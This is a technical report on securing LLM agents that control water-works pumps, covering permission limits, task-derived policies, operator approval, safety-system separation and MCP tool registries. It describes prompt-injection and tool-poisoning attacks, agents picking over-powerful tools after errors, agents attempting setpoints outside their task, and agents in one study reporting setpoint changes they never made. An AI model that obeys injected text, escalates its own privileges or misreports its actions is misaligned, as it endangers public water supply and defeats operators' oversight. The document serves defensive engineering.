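Some combinations of permissions are dangerous even before an agent uses them. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that an agent should never have all three of these in one session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Suppose the agent that drafts work orders could read contractors' notes, read the PLC programs and email contractors. A hidden instruction in a note could then make it email the programs to an attacker. Removing any one of those permissions would block this attack. Withdrawing access to the PLC programs halfway through the session wouldn't be enough, because the agent may already have read them. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep the restriction in force until the session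 ends and its contents are discarded.

They also propose lending extra permissions for short periods. Each loan lasts at most 60 ÷ *w* minutes, where *w* is a weight for how powerful the permission is. With their example weights, an agent could hold a read permission (*w* = 1) for 60 minutes and a write permission (*w* = 3) for 20. Each loan also uses up a budget, which limits how much an agent can borrow and for how long. They demonstrate the idea only in a short simulation with illustrative values, so there is no evidence yet of how it would affect real work.

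Rules that forbid combinations of action types can miss an attack that uses the same type of action as the legitimate task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. In 14 of the 18 remaining cases listed (78%), the attack and the legitimate task used the same type of action. Lowering a pump's speed for maintenance and lowering it to cause a shortage are also the same type of action, so the water works has to check speeds and totals too.

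### Microsoft's agents in datacentre networks

Malik and colleagues at Microsoft report eight months of results from agents that help manage the networks of hundreds of datacentres. The system covers more than 20 specialised agents, more than 30 tools and 123 people. Each request must pass five permission layers, and the last four closely match the tool, function, parameter and context checks at the water works.

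| Layer | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to an approved security group |
| Tool | An agent may use the service that maps the network but not the one that connects to devices |
| Function | It may read information about a device but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod", for production |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices |

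Before these layers, the system validates a combined identity of the user's token and the agent's own identity. It also hides unlisted tools from the agent's model, so the model has no description of them to act on.

The team that runs each tool writes its permissions in a text file, and another person has to approve any change. Central administrators wrote the rules for the first three months. After the tool teams took over, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Malik and colleagues warn that this assumes the teams know enough about security. A plant could divide the work similarly, with the process engineer setting the speed limits and a security specialist reviewing them. Microsoft's changes take effect within 30 seconds of approval, which a plant owner might not want for a limit on a running pump.

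| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Detected attempts to escalate privileges | 47, all blocked |
| Unauthorized writes | 0 |
| Legitimate operations wrongly refused | 0.3% |
| Delay added by the checks | 3.2 milliseconds on average, 8.1 at the 99th percentile |
| Agent operations | 450 a day |

The pump agent could easily tolerate this delay. If nearly all of the 450 daily operations were legitimate, a false-refusal rate of 0.3% would mean one or two wrong refusals a day (0.003 × 450 = 1.35). A datacentre team can probably accept that, but a plant would have to know which requests the checks were refusing, because one wrong refusal during the morning peak could matter more than a hundred at night.

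The system's builders reported these results themselves, and the 47 attempts include only those they detected. Malik and colleagues also found that agents regularly try to use tools outside their scope because the model incorrectly treats them as available. Some of the 47 attempts may therefore have been mistakes rather than attacks, which would make them weaker evidence that the system can resist a determined attacker.

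There were no unauthorized writes partly because the system lets agents write to monitoring and corporate systems but not to the core platform or network devices. When a device needs a change, an agent hands the job to a fixed procedure that people have already reviewed. The pump agent at the water works does change equipment, so the study cannot show that parameter limits would keep it safe.

A wrong setting in a datacentre network can cut off millions of users, but unlike one in an industrial plant, it doesn't usually damage a pump or leave a town without water. For industrial plants, the study is most useful as evidence that a company can run layered checks at this scale with little delay. Malik and colleagues say their design does not fully address cases where one agent's output feeds another. At the water works, a contractor's hidden instruction reaches the pump agent in this way.

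### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Even with correct limits, an agent may have several permitted tools for the same job and choose the most powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure this. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did it in more than 30% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues cite this finding in support of their proposal.

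Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are standard tools and three have more power than the task needs. One task is to record that an employee has a new manager. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a more powerful one bypasses them by writing directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. Yang and colleagues count a scenario against the agent if, within five turns, it uses a more powerful tool before trying all three standard tools.

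The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model. Errors were the main trigger. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one standard tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. These tasks cover cloud services, connected devices and security operations, and the benchmark has no category for industrial control.

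In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had also tested. The last column below counts every scenario in which the model used a powerful tool at any point, even if it had first tried all the standard ones.

| Model | Yang and colleagues' rate | Rate in the rerun | Any use of a powerful tool in the rerun |
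|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Of these seven models, four exceeded 30% in the original study and two did in the rerun. The teams ran the models differently, so "6 of 11" is not a fixed property of the models. The original measure can also make a model look more careful than it is. For example, Kimi K2.5 usually tried every standard tool once and then used a powerful one, although repeating a standard call would have worked.

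Parkinson and colleagues then added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". With labels alone, most models used powerful tools later but not much less often. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. It still did not do so in almost half of the scenarios, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels only in addition to enforced limits.

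General safety training doesn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues found that one such method made Qwen2.5-7B far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but increased how often it chose over-powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at avoiding such tools did better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

The safest course for the water works is to leave the PLC programming tool out of the pump agent's role, so that the agent cannot use it when the pump-speed tool returns an error. The agent should also have instructions for handling errors, for instance to retry twice and then alert the control room. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios because it often stopped and reported the failure. Stopping counts as a failure to finish under the benchmark, but it might be the best outcome at a plant with an operator on duty.

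The agent's plan also affects how much access it needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an owner can cut a plan's permissions to the minimum and still grant too much if a less intrusive plan would have worked. To find out why pump P-102 is using more power, an agent could read that pump's history on a server at the plant, or it could send the whole historian to a cloud service for analysis. Even if the cloud plan requests only the permissions it needs, it gives the agent more access than the task requires.

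### Fixed policies and policies derived from each task

A fixed policy gives an agent the same permissions for every task. This works for a program with one purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance, whereas a general-purpose agent has no purpose beyond the user's latest request. Tiffany and colleagues describe an assistant that needs a tool for sending money to refund a payment, but not to summarise an inbox. A fixed policy must either allow the tool for both tasks, which risks theft during the inbox task, or forbid it for both, which blocks the refund.

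A task-derived policy is different for each request. In Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built, the process has four steps:

1. An LLM reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no emails, web pages or other outside text that could contain an attacker's instructions.
2. It writes rules for which tools the agent may call, in what order and with what values.
3. A separate program checks every call against the rules. For the refund, it allows a payment only after the agent has read the list of transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount on that list.
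4. If the program refuses a call, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

Some tasks, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on outside text. For these, Sapien leaves a gap in the rules and fills it after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the permissions.

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler task-derived policy that lists only the names of permitted tools. They assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether each policy would still allow the attack. They used two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which has mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has longer ones. They designed the Toolathlon attacks to use the same tools as the legitimate task.

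| | No policy | List of tool names | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks blocked (four models) | 0% | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Toolathlon attacks blocked (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time for a Toolathlon task | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

Restricting an agent to a list of tool names does little when an attacker needs only the tools that the task needs, as at the water works. Sapien's limits on values and order doubled the share of Toolathlon attacks blocked, but more than a third still got through. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. Some of these failures came from rules that were too literal, such as one that required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". A plant could have the same problem if an engineer writes "pump 2" and the tool uses "P-102".

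In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an LLM also derives a policy from each task, but it can propose changes as the agent learns more. A deterministic program checks whether each change narrows or widens the permissions. Narrower permissions take effect at once, while wider ones need approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval, and attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. These results don't show that Progent is safer than Sapien, because the tests differed. Shi and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded, so their figure includes the model's own resistance to planted text. Tiffany and colleagues gave the model no credit for resistance.

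Fixed policies can also stop nearly all attacks, but some of them block much of the legitimate work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two on AgentDojo, and both cut attack success below 1%. Agents completed 62.5% of legitimate tasks under a policy based on where data came from and 33.2% under a stricter one that tracked information flow, compared with 83.7% under AgentDojo's own tool filter. A policy can block more work when the tasks differ from those it was developed for. In *ActGov* (2026), agents completed 77% of one set of tasks with no defence and 60% with a policy developed for similar tasks. With a policy developed for a different benchmark, no attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 10% of the tasks.

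A policy's quality matters more than whether it is fixed. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), correct policies for each task held attack success at 0%, even against attackers who adapted to the defence. When an LLM selected the policies, these adaptive attackers succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the other three groups. A correct rule can still permit harm that its author didn't foresee. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls. The software let very few of AgentDojo's attacks through, but attackers could still divert payments to payees that the rules already recognised.

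All these tests used simulated office and consumer tasks, so their percentages don't carry over to a plant, though the trade-off between security and usefulness probably does. The pump agent has one narrow job, so a process engineer can write and test a fixed policy for it. The work order then needs to supply only the pump number and a time window, in fixed fields that an engineer has approved. The agent doesn't have to wait for a new policy, which took Sapien 148 seconds on average to write on Toolathlon.

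A task-derived policy makes more sense for an agent that investigates faults, because its owner cannot predict which histories and manuals it will need. Under the intersection rule, the agent gets only the permissions that both its role and the policy allow, so an agent with a read-only role cannot change a speed even if the LLM writes too broad a policy for the task. Too narrow a policy would still stop the agent from finding the fault.

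Neither kind of policy can check everything an agent writes. In 84% of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien failed to block, telling harmful from legitimate behaviour required judging meaning, usually the meaning of a file or message. For example, an attacker could get the agent that drafts work orders to write that P-102's bearings are sound when they are failing. The agent would be using the right tool on the right pump, and the false statement would give the gateway no number to check.

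## Whether an agent may change the physical process

Before limiting which speeds the pump agent may request, its owner has to decide whether an LLM should change pump speeds at all. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved. Microsoft lets its agents change network devices only through procedures that people have already tested. Some control engineers think agents should be able to act without waiting for anyone.

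### Four levels of authority

The owner can choose a different level of authority for each task.

| Level | What the agent does at the water works | Remaining barriers before the pump | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Explains why P-102 is using more power | The agent has no way to send a command | Speed, because an engineer has to work out and enter any change |
| Recommend | Puts "run P-102 at 65%" on the operator's screen | The operator's decision, the gateway, the PLC | Minutes per change, and all changes when nobody is watching |
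| Trigger a fixed procedure | Starts "replace a failed pump" | The procedure's own checks, the gateway, the PLC | Responses to situations for which nobody wrote a procedure |
| Write setpoints | Requests any speed from 60% to 80% | The gateway's limits, the PLC, any safety system | Little speed, but much more effort on testing and monitoring |

A read-only agent can do much of the work that suits a language model, such as comparing pump P-102's vibration history with its manual and past repair reports. No hidden instruction can make it send a command, but the agent can still mislead people, for instance with a false report on the pump's bearings.

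Operators can act on a recommendation more quickly because they only have to approve a specific change. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an LLM that read live data from a test rig and advised operators on bringing it from idle to power. The LLM suggested moving the control rod in steps of 5%, waiting 30 seconds after each step and holding at 80% for a decision, which lets the operator check the rig's response before continuing. Even advice needs preparation, and *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM advice in industry, lists a site-specific safety review, validated plant models, operator training and accountable approval among the requirements for any deployment.

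### What the December 2025 guidance advises against

CISA and its partners write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice when AI directly influences control.

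This advice does not rule out an agent that makes operating decisions within limits, but the boundary between an operating decision and a safety decision depends on circumstances. Lowering all three pumps to 60% on an ordinary night saves electricity. If firefighters are drawing water from the hydrants, the same command could leave them without pressure, so the owner cannot permanently classify the pump-speed tool as harmless. For active systems, CISA and its partners suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person has to step in. At the water works, an open hydrant or a falling tank level could suspend the agent's authority to lower speeds.

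### Handing the change to a fixed procedure

Suppose all three pumps are running at 66.7% when P-102 fails. The other two deliver 2 × 1.25 × 66.7 ≈ 167 litres a second, 83 less than the town needs. The pump agent may raise them only to 80%, which would still leave the town 50 short. A process engineer could write a procedure for this failure and load it into the PLC:

1. Confirm from the motor current and the flow meter that P-102 has stopped.
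2. Check that P-101 and P-103 have no active faults.
3. Raise both pumps in small steps to 100%, checking the outlet pressure after each step.
4. If any reading leaves its permitted range, hold the current speeds and alert the control room.

The agent sends only a start signal, which the filter in front of the PLC would have to allow. If a hijacked agent starts the procedure while P-102 is running, the PLC stops the procedure at step 1. The engineer can test every branch in advance. The procedure can also safely run the pumps above the agent's 80% limit and restore the full 250 litres a second.

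Microsoft's datacentre agents hand device changes to procedures of this kind, which Malik and colleagues call playbooks. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start the approval process, regardless of its record.

Fixed procedures are hardest to write for rare faults. An engineer can prepare for one failed pump, but perhaps not for a failed pump, a stuck valve and a false level reading together. An agent can also start a sound procedure at the wrong time. Each choice a procedure leaves to the agent brings the agent closer to direct control. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), an LLM proposes how much water to drain from a tank and for how long. A procedure that accepted any values for the amount and duration could empty the tank, so it would need its own limits on both.

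### The case for letting agents act alone

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) argues for LLM agents that can offer full autonomy as well as assistance. It cites an estimate that more than 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030. Its stronger argument is that operators get little practice with rare faults, have to act under time pressure, and often rely on memory instead of the official procedure. An agent could read the alarms and the plant's documents in seconds, at any hour, and act before the fault spreads.

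Their evidence comes from two tests. In one, LLMs had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation in 180 randomly generated diagrams of plant states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, with up to five rounds of correction. In the other, an LLM controlled two laboratory heaters about as well as a PID controller, the standard automatic controller in industry. Neither result shows an advantage over existing methods. Ordinary search software can find a route through a diagram of 25 states, and a plant has no reason to replace a PID controller with an LLM that only matches it. The case for autonomy depends on handling faults that nobody programmed for, which is much harder to test.

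The operating evidence for closed-loop AI, such as that from Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, comes from older kinds of machine learning, not LLMs.

In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs are unsuited to issuing direct commands because they may propose physically impossible actions, produce poor solutions or take too long. Their system uses an LLM to forecast water demand from descriptions of local events, and a separate machine-learning optimizer to set the pumps and valves. They tested it on a simulated network with 92 points of demand.

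| Controller | Pressure above the upper limit | Pressure below the lower limit | Energy (MWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.0 |
| Optimizer alone | 19.6% | 17.7% | 3.0 |
| Optimizer with the LLM's six-hour forecasts | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.9 |

The forecasts improved the optimizer on all three measures. But the fixed rules were far better at preventing low pressure, which leaves taps dry and firefighters short of water. A real utility could hardly accept a low-pressure rate of 15%. Wen and colleagues didn't test an LLM that commanded the pumps directly, so their results don't show whether one would do worse.

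The water works might not need an LLM for routine speed changes. With three pumps running, the right speed is the demand divided by 3.75, which an engineer can program into a PLC in a few lines. CISA and its partners advise owners to check whether an established technology meets the need before they consider AI.

### Experiments with LLM agents in control

Three studies give a better idea of how LLM agents behave when they can act. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, connected agents to a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, simulated a mixing plant with faults. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a power grid on which agents decided whether solar installations could export more electricity, which can push the voltage above its limit.

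| Experiment | Models | Trials | Successes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim: bring humidity or temperature into a target band | GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 runs | 12 | A safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands |
| Vyas and colleagues: recover from a fault | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 runs | 60 | None |
| Vyas and colleagues: the same task | GPT-4o-mini | 60 runs | 51 | Switched on equipment that the plan did not permit |
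| Xia: handle unsafe requests, with no outside check | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 | 330 decisions | 322 | 8 voltage violations |
| Xia: the same decisions, with an outside check | The same three | 330 decisions | 329 | 1 voltage violation |

The real plant gives the most useful evidence, although it is a research facility and there were only 14 runs. A software safety layer outside the agent checked every command, including which setpoint it named, the size of the change and the total change so far. Of the 25 commands it refused, 15 named a setpoint the agent was not allowed to use, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it was allowed to use, so it had to learn this from refusals. Not all of the refused commands were dangerous, but without the safety layer they would all have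 reached the controller. An agent will try any setpoint that seems connected to its goal, so an owner has to assume that it will try to control equipment outside its task.

All nine of GPT-4o-mini's failures in the mixing plant involved a degraded pump or a faulty sensor. With the degraded pump, 71 of the 184 pieces of equipment it switched on should have stayed off. With the faulty sensor, it chose a bypass when the normal route still worked. Agents that intervene needlessly can look capable when every test scenario calls for action. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) avoids this by including five scenarios, out of 13 on a simulated chemical plant, in which the correct response is to do nothing.

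In Xia's tests, the outside check mattered mainly when something misled the agents. When an attacker falsified the data from the solar equipment, most agents noticed because they also chose to read customers' electricity meters. When Xia added a note that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests and Sonnet approved one. Wrong records of how the equipment was wired caused the other five violations.

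Xia also found that a check is of little use if it relies on the same data as the agent. Under the attack, a conventional check based on the falsified data approved 95% of unsafe requests. A check that also used the customers' meters approved 3.1%, or 20% after the attacker adapted to it. The gateway's demand rule at the water works is similarly vulnerable to a falsified demand figure. The gateway could compare that figure with the tank level, which falls whenever the pumps deliver less than the town uses.

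These rates cannot predict how often an agent would cause harm in a plant. Xia deliberately placed requests close to the voltage limit, and Vyas and colleagues told the agents which fault had occurred. In a real plant, most decisions would be easier than the ones Xia tested, but the agent would also have to diagnose the fault.

### Whether an operator's approval is a real check

An operator can catch an agent's mistake only with information that doesn't come from the agent. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes during that time and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant.

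Suppose P-102 has failed and the agent asks to run P-101 and P-103 at 85%, with the explanation "restores supply to the town". The gateway should show the operator the following, using readings from the PLC:

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Change | P-101 and P-103 from 66.7% to 85% |
| Resulting flow | 212.5 litres a second, against demand of 250 |
| Independent evidence | Tank level falling, P-102 motor current at zero |
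| Time left | One hour until the tank is empty at the current speeds |

The second row shows that the agent's explanation is wrong, because the town would still be 37.5 litres a second short. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear at the machine.

The operator needs enough time to use this information:

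time to review = time until harm − time for the agent's answer − time for the change to take effect

With two pumps at 66.7%, the shortfall is 83.3 litres a second, so a tank holding 300,000 litres lasts 60 minutes. In the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini took about half a minute on average to produce a recovery. If the pumps need 10 minutes to speed up, the operator has about 49 minutes to review the recovery, which is plenty. A pressure surge that could burst a pipe in seconds leaves no time for review, so fixed automation has to handle it.

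Many process decisions are slow enough for a person to review. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes an operator who compares two aeration plans before a shift by forecasting their effects over the next 12 to 36 hours. The number of decisions can be a bigger problem than their speed. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) describes a scenario in which an LLM gives aeration advice every hour and advice on chemicals and sludge every two hours. That makes 36 recommendations a day, or 12 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 100 is wrong, operators see a wrong one about every eight shifts and approve nearly 100 good ones for each wrong one.

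People find it hard to stay alert under those conditions, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which people did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Those without it did better. CISA and its partners warn of the same overreliance in control rooms, and that operators may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. An owner could measure the problem by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and counting how often operators approve it, with the gateway set to block the action.

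Operator approval is least reliable in an emergency. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. An operator cannot properly review an agent's plan during such a flood of alarms, and Vyas and colleagues cite these floods as a reason for more autonomy. But the agent is also more likely to be wrong then, because many readings are abnormal at once. For emergencies that engineers have foreseen, a tested procedure that starts automatically or at the press of a button avoids both problems. The agent could meanwhile group the alarms by likely cause, provided that the operator can still see the originals.

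### Constant oversight and the people available

US officials disagreed in October 2026 about whether a person can always be involved. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection told a Washington conference that a human always has to be in the loop (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents with restricted privileges do the work and report back, while monitoring them continuously.

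Phogat and Rojas were both discussing office IT, where staff can often undo a mistake. Mistakes in a plant are harder to undo, so Phogat's position is stronger there, but Rojas's point about staffing still applies. A lone night operator at a water works cannot approve every 10-minute speed change. Rojas's proposal is weak on reporting, since Joo and Kim's agents reported changes that never happened. The monitoring has to use readings from the equipment rather than the agents' reports.

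At the water works, an operator could approve changes that are unusual and slow, such as running a pump above 80%. The failed-pump procedure could start without approval because engineers have tested it. If the owner wants an LLM agent to make routine changes between 60% and 80%, the agent should at first only recommend them, so that engineers can compare its choices with the PLC's simple calculation. It needs write access only if it does better than the calculation. It could then make small changes on its own, within the demand rule, while an operator watches the tank level and can stop it. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told the same conference that the people responsible for an agent need "a kill switch".

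### Why the safety system stays out of reach

Suppose the water works has a safety instrumented system that cuts power to all three pumps when pressure in the main approaches the pipe's limit. The system has its own pressure sensor, controller and switches, so if every other control fails and the pumps push too much water into a full network, it still stops them.

That protection depends on its independence from the agent. Suppose the pipe would reach a dangerous pressure once a year without the safety system, and the system fails one time in 1,000. If those failures are independent of whatever raises the pressure, the pipe reaches a dangerous pressure about once in 1,000 years. If the agent can also raise the safety system's pressure limit or switch the system off, one hijacking or mistake could both cause the pressure and remove the protection. In the worst case, the rate returns to once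 a year.

The agents in *OperAItor* (2026), a simulated chemical plant, work above the basic control system and may not bypass its independent protective logic. A real plant has to enforce this separation physically as well as in software. In 2017, attackers reached the engineering workstation for the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them with malware called Triton. A key switch on the controllers was set to allow programming. The attack was discovered because some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. The water works should keep the equivalent switch on its own safety controllers locked against programming, run no agent on their engineering workstation, and leave the safety program out of any project that a code-writing agent can edit. The pump agent may receive the safety system's status through a one-way connection.

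The safety system acts only when the process crosses one of its limits, so it does not prevent harm that occurs within them. It would not respond if a town's water supply were 25 litres a second too low, a pump with bad bearings were wearing out, or electricity were being wasted for months. It also covers only the dangers that engineers identified when they designed it.

An attacker can even use the safety system to cause an outage. Persuading the agent to run all three pumps at 80% when the tanks are full might raise the pressure until the safety system cuts power to the pumps. The shutdown protects the pipe, but the town loses its entire supply of 250 litres a second until someone restarts the pumps. A gateway rule that caps total flow when the tanks are nearly full would block the request before the pressure rises.

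## Tool registries and allow-lists

The gateway's rules, such as the speed range and the minimum total for the three pumps, apply to requests made through a particular tool. They give little protection if somebody can change what that tool does, or if the agent can reach another tool without such rules. An owner therefore needs a tool registry, which is the authoritative list of approved tools. Each agent also needs an allow-list, which permits some of those tools and blocks everything else. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend listing approved versions as well as tools, and checking regularly that they are still secure.

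### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's software connects to it. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, each tool has a definition, whose fields Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out. At the water works, the gateway could act as the MCP server for the pump-speed tool and offer this definition:

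| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | waterworks.pumps.request_speed |
| Description | Requests a new speed for one pump and returns the speed after the change |
| Input schema | Pump: P-101, P-102 or P-103. Speed: a number from 60 to 80, in per cent |
| Output schema | Pump, old speed, new speed |
| Annotations | Not read-only |

A schema is a machine-readable statement of which values a message may contain. A change of speed then takes five steps:

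1. The client sends a "tools/list" request, and the server returns the definitions of its tools.
2. The client puts the definitions into the model's input, together with the task.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, for example P-102 and 74.
4. The client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and those inputs. The server checks them and carries out the change.
5. The server returns a result, which the client adds to the model's input. If the model had asked for 84%, the result would be an error explaining the permitted range, so that the model could correct itself.

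The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also leaves the safety of each tool to whoever runs the server.

### A description is also an instruction

The model reads tool descriptions to choose which tool to use, so whoever writes a description writes part of the model's input. That text can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. Suppose the water works adds a supplier's weather tool, and its description ends by saying that pumps should run at 60% whenever rain is likely. The pump agent might then set the pumps to 60% with the pump-speed tool, which is genuine and approved. Security researchers call this tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection in which the injected text is in a tool's description instead of a maintenance note.

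A tool's description can also mislead an agent without containing instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and they recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes notes about a tool's priority that lead a model to choose it over trusted alternatives. It also describes instructions written in invisible characters, which a human reviewer would miss.

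Annotations are no more reliable. A server can label its tool "read-only", but the label is only the server's claim. The specification calls every annotation a hint, and clients must distrust hints by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The water works should therefore have a reviewer decide how dangerous a tool is, whatever its label.

### The registry entry for the pump-speed tool

The agent registry lists who may make requests, and the tool registry lists what they may request. The entry for the pump-speed tool could look like this:

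| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | waterworks.pumps.request_speed | Separates the tool from others with a similar name |
| Owner | A named process engineer, with a named deputy | Somebody answers for faults and proposes changes |
| Version | 1.4.2 | Staff can match the tool to its test results and known flaws |
| Cryptographic hash | Definition: 9f3a…c21e. Software package: 41b7…08dd | Any change to either one becomes visible |
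| Input limits | The three pumps; 60% to 80%; at most 5 points in 10 minutes; the three speeds total at least 200 | The gateway refuses anything else |
| Required permission | Write access to pump speeds | The agent's token must include it |
| Risk class | High, because it changes the physical process | Sets how much testing and approval an update needs |
| Review date | 31 March 2027 | The owner confirms that the plant still needs the tool |

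Each hash is a digest, like the one that identifies the agent's own program. The tool needs one hash for its definition and another for its software because the two can change separately. The first stops matching if someone rewrites the description, and the second stops matching if someone changes the code. The gateway has to compute the first hash from a fixed layout of the definition, or a harmless change in spacing or field order would look like tampering.

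The entry also contains limits that the input schema does not. The schema can restrict one request to a speed between 60% and 80%, but it has no access to the pumps' current speeds, so it cannot express the rate limit or the limit on the total.

### From submission to withdrawal

A new tool, or a new version of an old one, goes through the same stages at the water works:

1. The process engineer submits the definition, the software, a list of the packages it depends on, and the reason the plant needs it.
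2. A security specialist who didn't write the tool reads its description as if it were an order to the agent, displays any invisible characters, and compares the description with the code. The engineer tests the tool on a simulated PLC, including requests that it should refuse.
3. When both are satisfied, the registry signs the entry, including the two hashes. The signature shows that the two reviewers approved exactly this entry, but it doesn't make the tool safe.
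4. The gateway verifies the signature and starts offering the tool to agents whose roles include it.
5. When an update appears, the approved version stays in service while the reviewers examine the differences. The new version gets its own entry and signature.
6. To withdraw the tool, staff mark the entry as withdrawn, and the gateway refuses the next call.

Reviewers could avoid relying on the supplier's wording. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) refers to TRUSTDESC, which generates a tool's description from its code. The test servers in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) also have a hardened version whose descriptions contain no policy. For a tool as simple as the pump-speed tool, an engineer can write the one-sentence description by hand.

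Updates to a server that offers several tools need particular care because they can add new ones. If version 1.5 of the pump software adds a tool that stops a pump, an allow-list that names only the server, rather than each tool, admits the new tool automatically.

An agent may keep trying to use a withdrawn tool if it relies on an old copy of the tool list. MCP servers state how long a client may treat the list as fresh, and the specification's example is five minutes. If the agent fetched the list at 13:59 and staff withdraw the tool at 14:00, the agent may still consider it available until 14:04. The gateway must therefore check the registry at every call. More generally, ASD's ACSC and its partners say that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only when it starts.

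Careful review also delays security fixes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) searched 119 public records of software flaws and confirmed that 24 concern MCP. Most of the 24 were critical or high in severity, and many let an attacker run commands or read files outside the permitted folder. If the approved version of a tool has such a flaw, it stays in use while the fixed version is reviewed. The water works could withdraw the tool during the review, since operators can set pump speeds through SCADA.

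### Malicious tools and the controls that stop them

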